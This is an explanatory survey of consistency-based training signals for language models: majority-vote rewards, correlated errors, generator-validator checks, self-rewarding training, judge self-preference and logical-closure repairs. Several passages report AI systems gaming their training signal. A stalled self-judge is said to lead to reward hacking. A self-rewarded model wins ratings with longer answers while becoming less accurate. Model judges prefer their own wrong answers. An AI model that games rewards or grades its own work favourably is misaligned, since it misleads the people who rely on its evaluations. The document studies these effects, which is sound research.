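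*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) uses the measured rate of disagreement between two predictors to bound their error. The result covers any number of labels and predictors that sometimes give no answer. With enough unlabelled data and predictors that largely agree, the rate at which one differs from the other is a good estimate of its error rate. However, unlabelled data can determine the labels only up to a permutation. For example, when there are two labels, two predictors that are independently wrong 10 percent of the time disagree on 18 percent of cases, and reversing all their labels makes them wrong 90 percent of the time without changing how often they disagree. The same ambiguity allows a consistent labelling to get every claim wrong, and a small number of gold labels can resolve it.

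The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. Blum and Mitchell doubted that it was plausible for web pages, even though different people usually write a page and the links to it. Dasgupta and colleagues say it holds only approximately at best. In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang proved that co-training can work under a much weaker condition, given sufficiently strong learning algorithms for each description.

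Two answers from one language model satisfy the assumption even less well, because both depend on what the model learned in pretraining. A misconception learned there can affect both answers equally, so a low rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee a low rate of error.

### The batch as the unit of analysis

Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than the original majority votes, even though the preceding point would seem to rule this out for models trained on those votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions together. Most samples for one question may share a wrong answer that has little in common with the wrong answers to other questions. They claim that only errors shared across questions do lasting damage to an update.

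A gradient is a direction of change for the network's parameters, here the one that raises the probability of a given response fastest. Weighting the gradient of each response by its advantage and adding up the responses to question i gives that question's contribution, gᵢ. The update for a batch of B questions is the sum

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B

Majority-vote rewards and gold labels contribute equally to the update on questions where the majority answer is correct, so the two updates can differ only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong.

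Wilson and colleagues found that, across three models, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In one model, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 or more questions, the other questions together therefore account for most of the change.

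Training on one question can therefore improve answers to another. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong but at least one sample was correct. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the majority-vote update would make correct answers more probable on 82 percent of these questions. Nearly all of this benefit came from the other questions in the batch, and the benefit was almost exactly as large as with gold labels.

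As with Zuo and colleagues' gains on easy problems, part of the benefit may come from the model giving readable final answers more often. Only 67 percent of its responses had one at the start of training, and both kinds of reward encourage readable answers on every question. This is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the two updates still agreed closely after 20 steps.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

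Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold-label update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥

The number β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold-label update that the votes fail to deliver. It works roughly like a smaller step size. E⊥ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere that gold labels wouldn't. Its relative size, R, is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_gold. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

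cosine = (1 − β) ÷ √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means that two updates have the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they have opposite directions. If one update is just a shrunken version of the other, the cosine is still 1.

The size of the misdirection depends on how errors add up. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end about 10 steps from the starting point, while a hundred steps in the same direction end 100 steps away. Proposition 2 of the paper applies this to a batch:

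R² = ε × (s_e² ÷ s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] ÷ [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and B is again the number of questions in the batch. For a single question, s_e is the typical length of the misdirected error and s_g is the typical length of the gold-label gradient. The alignment terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much the errors and the gold-label gradients, respectively, point in the same direction across questions. Both are 0 when the directions are unrelated.

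Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of majorities are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. The table gives R for unrelated errors and for errors as aligned as the gold-label gradients.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Aligned errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
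| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Misdirection disappears as the batch grows if the errors are unrelated, whatever share of the majorities is wrong, although the error rate affects how large the batch has to be. When errors are aligned, misdirection never falls below ε × (s_e ÷ s_g) × √(ρ_e ÷ ρ_g), which is 0.40 here, however large the batch is.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was correct on only about a third of the questions in the first batch, but the errors caused by wrong majorities were about as unrelated to one another as the updates from a random reward. Their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, compared with 0.022 for the gold-label gradients on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the others.

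### Comparing the updates on five models

To compare the two rewards, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response and computed the update that each reward would have produced from the same responses. Even two gold-label updates differ in direction if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into two halves and used the cosine between the halves' gold-label updates as a ceiling. They then compared the majority-vote update on one half with the gold-label update on the other. They corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions to estimate what the cosine would be for a very large batch.

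| Model | Gold labels on both halves | Votes on one half, gold labels on the other | Estimate for a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error. The estimates are less certain for the Llama models, whose 95 percent intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94.

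The comparison leaves out questions on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because gold labels then produce no update to compare with. Majority votes can still produce an update on these questions, and when every sample is wrong, that update rewards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 questions in the Qwen3-4B-Base batch, the estimated cosine for a very large batch stayed near 1, at 0.985, but R within the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors still seem to cancel, but more slowly.

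### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

Some label errors don't change the expected direction of the update. Suppose each gold reward is flipped at random with probability ε. A correct response then has an expected reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. Because an advantage depends only on differences within a group, the expected update shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction. At a flip rate of 30 percent, it is 40 percent of its original size.

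Wilson and colleagues tested this on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They also flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The table gives the estimated cosine similarity with the gold-label update for a very large batch.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
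| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30 percent, the rule turns the update slightly away from the gold-label direction, even though more than two thirds of the rewards are still right. All the flipped rewards favour short responses, so their effects add up across questions.

Majority-vote rewards behaved like the random flips, with a cosine of 0.997. Rewarding self-certainty gave a cosine of 0.902 on the same model and only 0.536 on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of this gap came from response length. Controlling for length raised the cosine to about 0.96 on both models, but it stayed below 0.8 on the two Llama models. A reward for certainty favours the same kind of response on every question, which may help explain why Rahman and colleagues saw it cause collapse in every setting.

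### Gold labels still give better results

Wilson and colleagues measured the agreement between the two updates only for single steps taken from the same parameters. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold labels, using 256 questions per step. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and by 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 samples differed much more, rising from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 percent with gold labels.

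Training on majority votes thus made the model give its majority answer more reliably, but training on gold labels did much more to improve the majority answer itself. Even so, after 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of 66 difficult test problems that started with a wrong majority answer had a correct one. That is 20 percent, compared with the 7 percent that Wilson and colleagues would expect from drawing new samples. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

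It is not clear why gold labels do better. If errors were not fully cancelling within a batch, a larger batch should help, but doubling it to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap. Errors may instead build up over time. The majority-vote errors at different steps were only slightly related, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would.

The training runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas the collapses described earlier came after hundreds, so Wilson and colleagues can't say whether errors stay unrelated for that long. Collapse stops when researchers remove the direction of change common to all questions, which suggests that errors do become related. The runs also used only one model, from a family known to improve even under rewards that have nothing to do with correctness.

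Other training set-ups may benefit less from cancellation. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction of the gold-label gradients begins to dominate at about 40 to 70 questions per batch, while Shafayat and colleagues used only 16. When a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the effects of the same wrong majority answers can add up. Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to have the largest advantage in this case and in subjects with widespread misconceptions. They tested only mathematics, where a mistake is often specific to one problem.

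Their results also complicate Shafayat and colleagues' finding that votes from the original model work about as well as fresh votes from the current model. After 20 steps, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but they produced only 63 percent of the gold-label part of the update, compared with 98 percent for fresh votes. The two findings are compatible because using the original model's votes mostly made the update smaller, and a model that takes smaller steps in nearly the right direction can still reach a similar accuracy.

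### Votes among different models

Different models often make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, and collecting votes from several models may not correct the misconceptions shared by samples from one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

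Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Choosing the best models from different companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others and would attract people and models with quite different backgrounds. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about GPQA-Diamond, and compares two models' agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key would also exaggerate similarity, since two models that were both right would be counted as sharing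 an error. But a tempting wrong answer can win a majority vote whether or not the models are related.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

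A correlation this high leaves little to gain from averaging. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance and a correlation of r between each pair, the error variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single forecast. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance by 15 percent, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation could never bring the total reduction above 23 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasts reduces it by 53 percent.

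*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the vote often did not. The paper attributes this to correlated errors. Differences in ability probably contributed too, because a vote that counts weak models equally can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent.

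Shared errors also affect evaluation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and compared the results with gold labels. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the same company. A model that grades its own answers has even more in common with the model it is grading.

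## Agreement between a model's answers and its own evaluations

A model can also be inconsistent by rejecting its own answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, it wrongly answered "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to illustrate a failure of generator-validator consistency, which requires a model to accept as validator the answers it produces as generator.

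A model that accepted all its own answers would look perfectly consistent, so Li and colleagues varied the correct verdict so that it couldn't be predicted. In some tasks, the generator wrote a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, and the validator had to accept the correct one and reject the wrong one. In others, the validator chose between two texts in random order. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent on either test. In June 2023, GPT-4 averaged 76 percent and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, averaged 60 percent.

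### Keeping the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B with a method they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question. For example, it answers "What is 89541 − 9374?" with 80167.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and the answer, and asks whether the computation is correct.
3. A program keeps the answer and the verdict if they agree, and discards both if they don't.
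4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the original model to reproduce the answers and verdicts that remain.
5. The fine-tuned model produces new answers and verdicts, and the process repeats from step 3.

No step uses gold labels. For comparison, the researchers also tried plain self-training, which fine-tunes the model on all the pairs, including those that disagree.

The six tasks were arithmetic, "plan arithmetic" (changing one number in an equation to reach a new total), trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and staying in a persona when the task conflicts with it. Average consistency rose from 65.1 to 85.9 percent after one round, 93.0 after two and 94.1 after three. With self-training, it was 63.4 percent. The table gives the accuracy of each role in percent before training, after one round and after three. GPT-4 graded the generator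 on the last three tasks.

| Task | Generator | Generator, self-training | Validator | Validator, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8 → 71.5 → 72.7 | 69.1 | 74.3 → 86.9 → 82.9 | 74.5 |
| Plan arithmetic | 44.1 → 63.1 → 47.5 | 43.4 | 97.0 → 96.5 → 96.3 | 97.1 |
| Trivia | 66.3 → 67.1 → 67.5 | 68.4 | 65.4 → 69.1 → 69.6 | 66.5 |
| Style | 89.2 → 92.2 → 88.4 | 88.4 | 75.4 → 82.7 → 85.3 | 75.2 |
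| Harmful questions | 75.4 → 86.6 → 83.7 | 75.2 | 85.7 → 96.2 → 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Persona | 41.8 → 77.7 → 83.7 | 40.4 | 81.7 → 91.6 → 99.6 | 82.1 |

The generator's average accuracy rose from 63.9 to 76.4 percent in the first round, but had fallen to 73.9 percent after two more rounds, although consistency kept rising. On trivia, the generator never matched plain self-training, and on style, its early lead had disappeared by the third round. Li and colleagues suggest that when one role is much stronger than the other, the pairs that agree mostly reflect the stronger role's ability, so only the weaker role improves.

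On the plan arithmetic task, consistency rose from 82.4 to 97.0 percent between the first and third rounds, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1 to 47.5 percent. This may have happened because the validator was prompted to check only whether the computation was correct. An answer that changed two numbers instead of one could pass even though it broke the rules of the task.

The method also depends on the model being fairly accurate to begin with. On the smaller Alpaca-7B, it raised consistency on harmful questions from 58 to 71 percent, but left the validator less accurate than self-training did (85.1 versus 89.9 percent). Li and colleagues suspect that too many of the consistent pairs were wrong.

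### From verdicts to scores

Later work compares the two roles' probabilities instead of their final answers. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that Gemma-2-2B confirmed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, its most probable continuation was "fruit", but it denied that olives are fruit. Checking only the generator's top answers would miss the poodle case. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure consistency as the correlation between the two roles' log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], over many candidate answers.

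RankAlign trains the validator to rank candidates in the same order as the generator. It takes two question-answer pairs, where the generator finds the answer in pair w more probable than the answer in pair l. If u is the log-probability that the validator says "Yes" to a pair, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(u_w − u_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.69 when the validator is equally confident in both pairs and approaches 0 as the validator becomes more confident in pair w. The formula contains no gold labels, although the candidate answers come from existing datasets.

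The correlation rose by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but accuracy did not rise with it. When Gemma-2-2B was asked which category a thing belongs to, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2, while a measure of how well the validator separates right from wrong answers fell from 97.0 to 93.5. On trivia questions, the correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, but a score for how highly the generator ranked the correct answer fell from 52.8 to 9.6. The validator also accepted only 39.8 percent of correct answers, down from 63.7 percent. The loss targets only the validator, but both roles use the same parameters, so training one can make the other worse. Two Llama models showed little change in the generator's accuracy on trivia.

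A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, argues that the two scores shouldn't match in the first place. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good validator accepts both, but a generator asked for an example will name helium far more often. The paper corrects for how common an answer is by also asking the model for an incorrect answer. If p_V is the validator's probability that an answer is correct, and p_G and p_G′ are the generator's probabilities of giving it when asked for a correct and an incorrect answer, then

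p_V ÷ (1 − p_V) ≈ p_G ÷ p_G′

Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that "heart attack" is a correct answer to a question, and equally sure of "myocardial infarction". When either phrase would suit the request, the model uses "heart attack" 40 percent of the time and "myocardial infarction" 2 percent of the time. Then p_G is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for "heart attack" and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for "myocardial infarction", while p_G′ is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The ratio of p_G to p_G′ is 19 for both phrases, the same as 0.95 ÷ 0.05. The relation is only approximate because a phrase may not be equally common in both kinds of response.

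The paper's training method, FLORA, aligns the generator's corrected score with the validator's. On programming exercises with Gemma-4-31B, the uncorrected generator score ranked a correct program above a wrong one 65.7 percent of the time. A simple correction for frequency raised this to 72.9 percent without training, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from the measure. FLORA raised it to 94.2 percent, while fine-tuning on gold labels alone reached 84.5 percent. But FLORA also uses some gold labels, so consistency isn't its only training signal. The paper also doesn't show that the model's most probable answers improve.

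### The model's judgement as the reward

Self-rewarding training uses the model's verdicts more directly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of evaluations that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. The new model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

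Filtering on agreement treats both the model's answers and its verdicts on them as fallible. It discards pairs in which the answer and verdict disagree, then trains the model on both the answers and the verdicts that remain. Self-rewarding training treats the verdict as the standard and does not test whether it is right. This method suits open-ended requests because its verdicts can make finer distinctions than "correct" and "incorrect", but the model will also learn any mistaken preferences in those verdicts.

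With GPT-4 as the outside judge, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 percent of the time after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4 percent after one round of self-rewarding and 20.4 percent after two. Human comparisons showed the same trend. But the average answer more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the ratings. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on school mathematics problems and from 35.5 to 31.9 percent on factual questions. The model apparently learned to write answers that people and GPT-4 preferred, but not to answer more questions correctly.

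The judge also improved, mostly because of human data. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1 to 78.7 percent when the researchers added the evaluation examples, and then only to 81.7 percent over the two rounds of self-rewarding. A successor, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also trains the model on grades of its own judgements. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of reasoning instead of whole answers.

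Another problem is that the best and worst answers become more alike from round to round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) shows that the DPO update then shrinks towards zero, much as a majority-vote reward stops changing the model once all samples agree. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, but the reward there is the log-probability of the model's own answer. This rewards certainty, so the guarantees don't show that a separately prompted judgement adds anything.

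### Is checking easier than producing?

A model's verdicts on its own answers may help improve accuracy because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Many puzzles, such as sudoku, take far less work to check than to solve. With facts, a model may recognise a correct answer that it failed to produce, much as a person can recognise a name in a list without being able to recall it.

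In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and compared their ability to produce the facts with their ability to verify them. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to verify longer when training moved on to unrelated facts. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced only the new answer but often accepted both, and a model that accepts both can't identify the old answer as out of date.

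A general ability to check answers isn't enough, however. Let a be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t the share of its correct answers that the validator accepts, and f the share of its wrong answers that the validator accepts. Among the accepted answers,

share correct = at ÷ [at + (1 − a)f]

The answers a validator accepts are more accurate than the generator's answers overall only if the validator accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The validator must therefore do better than chance on the mistakes that the generator actually makes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between these two accuracies the verifier gain. It found that this gain predicts how much accuracy improves when a model keeps answering until the validator accepts.

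Question 2 from the earlier voting example, where a misconception is more common than the correct answer, shows what a validator can add. Suppose an independent validator accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. A second validator shares the misconception, so it accepts the misconception 80 percent of the time and any other answer, including the correct one, 20 percent of the time.

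| | All samples | Accepted by the independent validator | Accepted by the validator with the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Misconception | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other wrong answers | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 50 |
| Share correct | 30% | 63% | 12% |

The independent validator more than doubles the share of correct training data and makes the correct answer the most frequent one, whereas a majority vote would pick the misconception. The validator that shares the misconception makes the training data worse than no filter would. It also accepts more of the generator's answers, so the model looks more consistent even though training on those answers would harm it.

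Li and colleagues compare a model's roles as generator and validator to the two descriptions of a web page in co-training, but two roles of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. The validator's practical value depends on how often it accepts the generator's own mistakes, and testing it on other mistakes can make it look much better than it is.

Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a false one 88 percent of the time. At these rates, keeping only the answers the model accepted would raise the share of correct answers from 50 to 87 percent. But the researchers had made up the false scores, and the model might accept its own wrong answers more often. In a similar test on music charts, models were worse at rejecting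 a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, the improvement from having a model check a generator's actual answers, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from having another model of the same family check them, and most from having a model of a different family do so. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and didn't gain more from checking themselves. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, but self-checking helped little on any task.

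One reason may be that recent models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a separate check to correct. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, since *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that a fixed validator helps less as the generator becomes stronger. The gains that Li and colleagues got from Alpaca-30B are therefore a poor guide to what current models would gain.

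### Self-preference

Model judges often rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. However, the apparent strength of the bias depends on the measure. One judge gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7 percent of competing answers.

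A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated this from bias by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with gold labels. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, with the pair shown in both orders. When only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its answer was the correct one about 97 percent of the time in mathematics. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to prefer their own answer more often.

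With a bias this large, filtering would remove few wrong answers. If a validator accepted 86 percent of the generator's wrong answers, filtering would raise the share of correct training data only from 80 to 82 percent, even if the validator accepted every correct answer. This estimate is rough because choosing between two answers is a different task from accepting a single one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers reflects its uncertainty on questions it finds hard, so favouritism may not be the main cause. The paper tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Some bias remained after this correction. The cause matters when deciding whether a judge treats other models fairly, but much less for training, because a wrong answer that passes the filter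 does the same damage whatever the reason it passed.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points to another cause: judges favour text that they find more predictable, whether or not they wrote it, and a model's own answers are usually predictable to it. This could affect self-rewarding training even though the same model writes and judges every candidate answer. If the judge favours the most predictable candidate, the reward strengthens what the model was already likely to write, as rewards for certainty do.

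Chen and colleagues found that models showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, and did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy as validators.

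## Agreement among logically related claims

A model that makes the same mistake when generating an answer and when checking it may still hold other beliefs that conflict with the mistake. For example, it may accept both that a pine is a vertebrate and that a pine is a tree. Comparing claims about different facts can therefore expose errors that repeated sampling and self-evaluation miss.

### Negation, implication and deductive closure

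Negation consistency requires a model to give a statement and its negation opposite labels, as in the Canberra example. Contrast-Consistent Search applies this rule to signals inside the network. Even large models have broken it. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that LLaMA-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

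Implication consistency is less demanding. If A implies B, a model breaks the rule only by labelling A true and B false, so a model that labels everything false never breaks it. Researchers therefore usually count only the rules whose condition the model labels true, and measure how often it also labels the conclusion true.

The deductive closure of a set of claims consists of those claims and everything that follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) set two goals for a model. The claims it assigns high probability to should be compatible with one another, and it should also assign high probability to their consequences. Even one claim has infinitely many consequences, so practical methods work with only a few of them.

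### Repairing answers with a solver

Some earlier systems corrected a model's answers without training it. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, stored yes-or-no answers from the question-answering model Macaw in a separate memory, each with a weight based on the model's confidence. They added 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A weighted MaxSAT solver then searched for the set of yes-or-no answers that minimised the total weight of overturned answers and broken rules.

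The test set had 12,525 claims about 85 animals and plants. Most were false, so the researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the model accepts. The solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 and consistency from 72.5 to 96.0, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

Macaw made the kind of errors that this method can correct. It accepted about 98 percent of the true claims, but only about 54 percent of the claims it accepted were true, so most of its false beliefs conflicted with many true ones. For example, it believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have created more conflicts, including one with "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "vertebrate". In another case, however, the solver introduced an error. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also believed that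 rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linked such traits to cats. Together these outweighed the correct answer, and the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-collected rules with a second model trained to detect whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The system, ConCoRD, passes this model's outputs to a solver. If the language model gives Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan, the second model can detect the contradiction, and the solver can change the less certain answer to Kabul.

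On the BeliefBank claims, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. Using the hand-collected rules instead gave slightly higher consistency, at 93.4, but an F1 of only 86.2. General rules about animals have exceptions, so enforcing the rules strictly can overturn correct answers. Both systems used a small set of gold labels to decide how much to weight the rules relative to the model's answers.

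### Which belief gives way

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to claim P, 0.95 to "P implies Q" and 0.3 to Q. These beliefs conflict, because Q must be true if P and the implication are both true. In fact, the implication is true but P and Q are both false, so the model's only mistake is believing P.

One way to repair the conflict is to treat the three beliefs as independent, multiply the probabilities of their labels, and choose the consistent labelling with the highest product. The model's original labels have a product of 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.532, but they are inconsistent. These are the four best alternatives:

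| P | P implies Q | Q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.228 |
| false | true | false | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.133 |
| false | true | true | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.057 |
| true | false | false | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.028 |

The best labelling makes all three true. The contradiction has gone, but the model now has two false beliefs instead of one.

If we add a second false consequence, R, with a probability of 0.2, and give "P implies R" a probability of 0.95, accepting everything gives a product of 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.043. Rejecting P, Q and R while keeping both implications gives 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.101, the highest product of any consistent labelling. The repair now rejects P, and every label is correct.

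If the implications are certain, P survives only when

p ÷ (1 − p) > product of (1 − qᵢ) ÷ qᵢ over all the consequences that the model doubts

Here p is the probability of P, and qᵢ is the probability of a consequence that the model considers less likely than not. Each of these doubtful consequences counts against P. The left side is 4, and the right side is 2.33 with Q alone and 9.33 with both Q and R. Consequences that the model already accepts don't count in P's favour, and the formula leaves them out because the model can keep them whether or not it keeps P.

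The repair favors the judgments with more combined weight, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that P, Q and R are all true and the model gives them the same probabilities as before. Without R, the repair corrects the model's doubt about Q, but adding R makes all three labels wrong. This kind of repair improves accuracy only if the model's correct judgments in a conflict usually have more combined weight than its incorrect ones.

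The number of claims also affects the result. If R were a paraphrase of Q, also with a probability of 0.3, treating the two as independent would count the doubt about Q twice. The right side would be 5.44, and the model would give up P without any new evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues worried that a few wrongly rejected consequences could overturn a true belief even when most of its consequences looked right. They therefore favoured labellings in which a claim and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved ConCoRD's results. But in the example where P, Q and R are all false, this adjustment would make the solver accept all three if beliefs and implications had equal weight.

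### Deductive Closure Training

Deductive Closure Training turns this kind of repair into training data. Akyürek and colleagues argue that models often judge the relation between two claims better than the claims themselves. A model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly once the prompt states that he lived from 1889 to 1977. The method uses this ability to produce pseudo-labels:

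1. The process starts from a set of short texts called seeds. The model can write these itself.
2. For each seed, the model writes some texts that the seed implies and others that contradict it. The prompts contain one to five examples of each relation.
3. In an optional double-check, the model judges whether each relation holds, and a program discards the texts that fail.
4. The model gives every text, including the seed, a probability of being true.
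5. A program chooses the most probable consistent labelling of the seed and its related texts.
6. Fine-tuning makes the texts labelled true more probable. For fact-checking tasks, it also teaches the model to answer "false" to the others.

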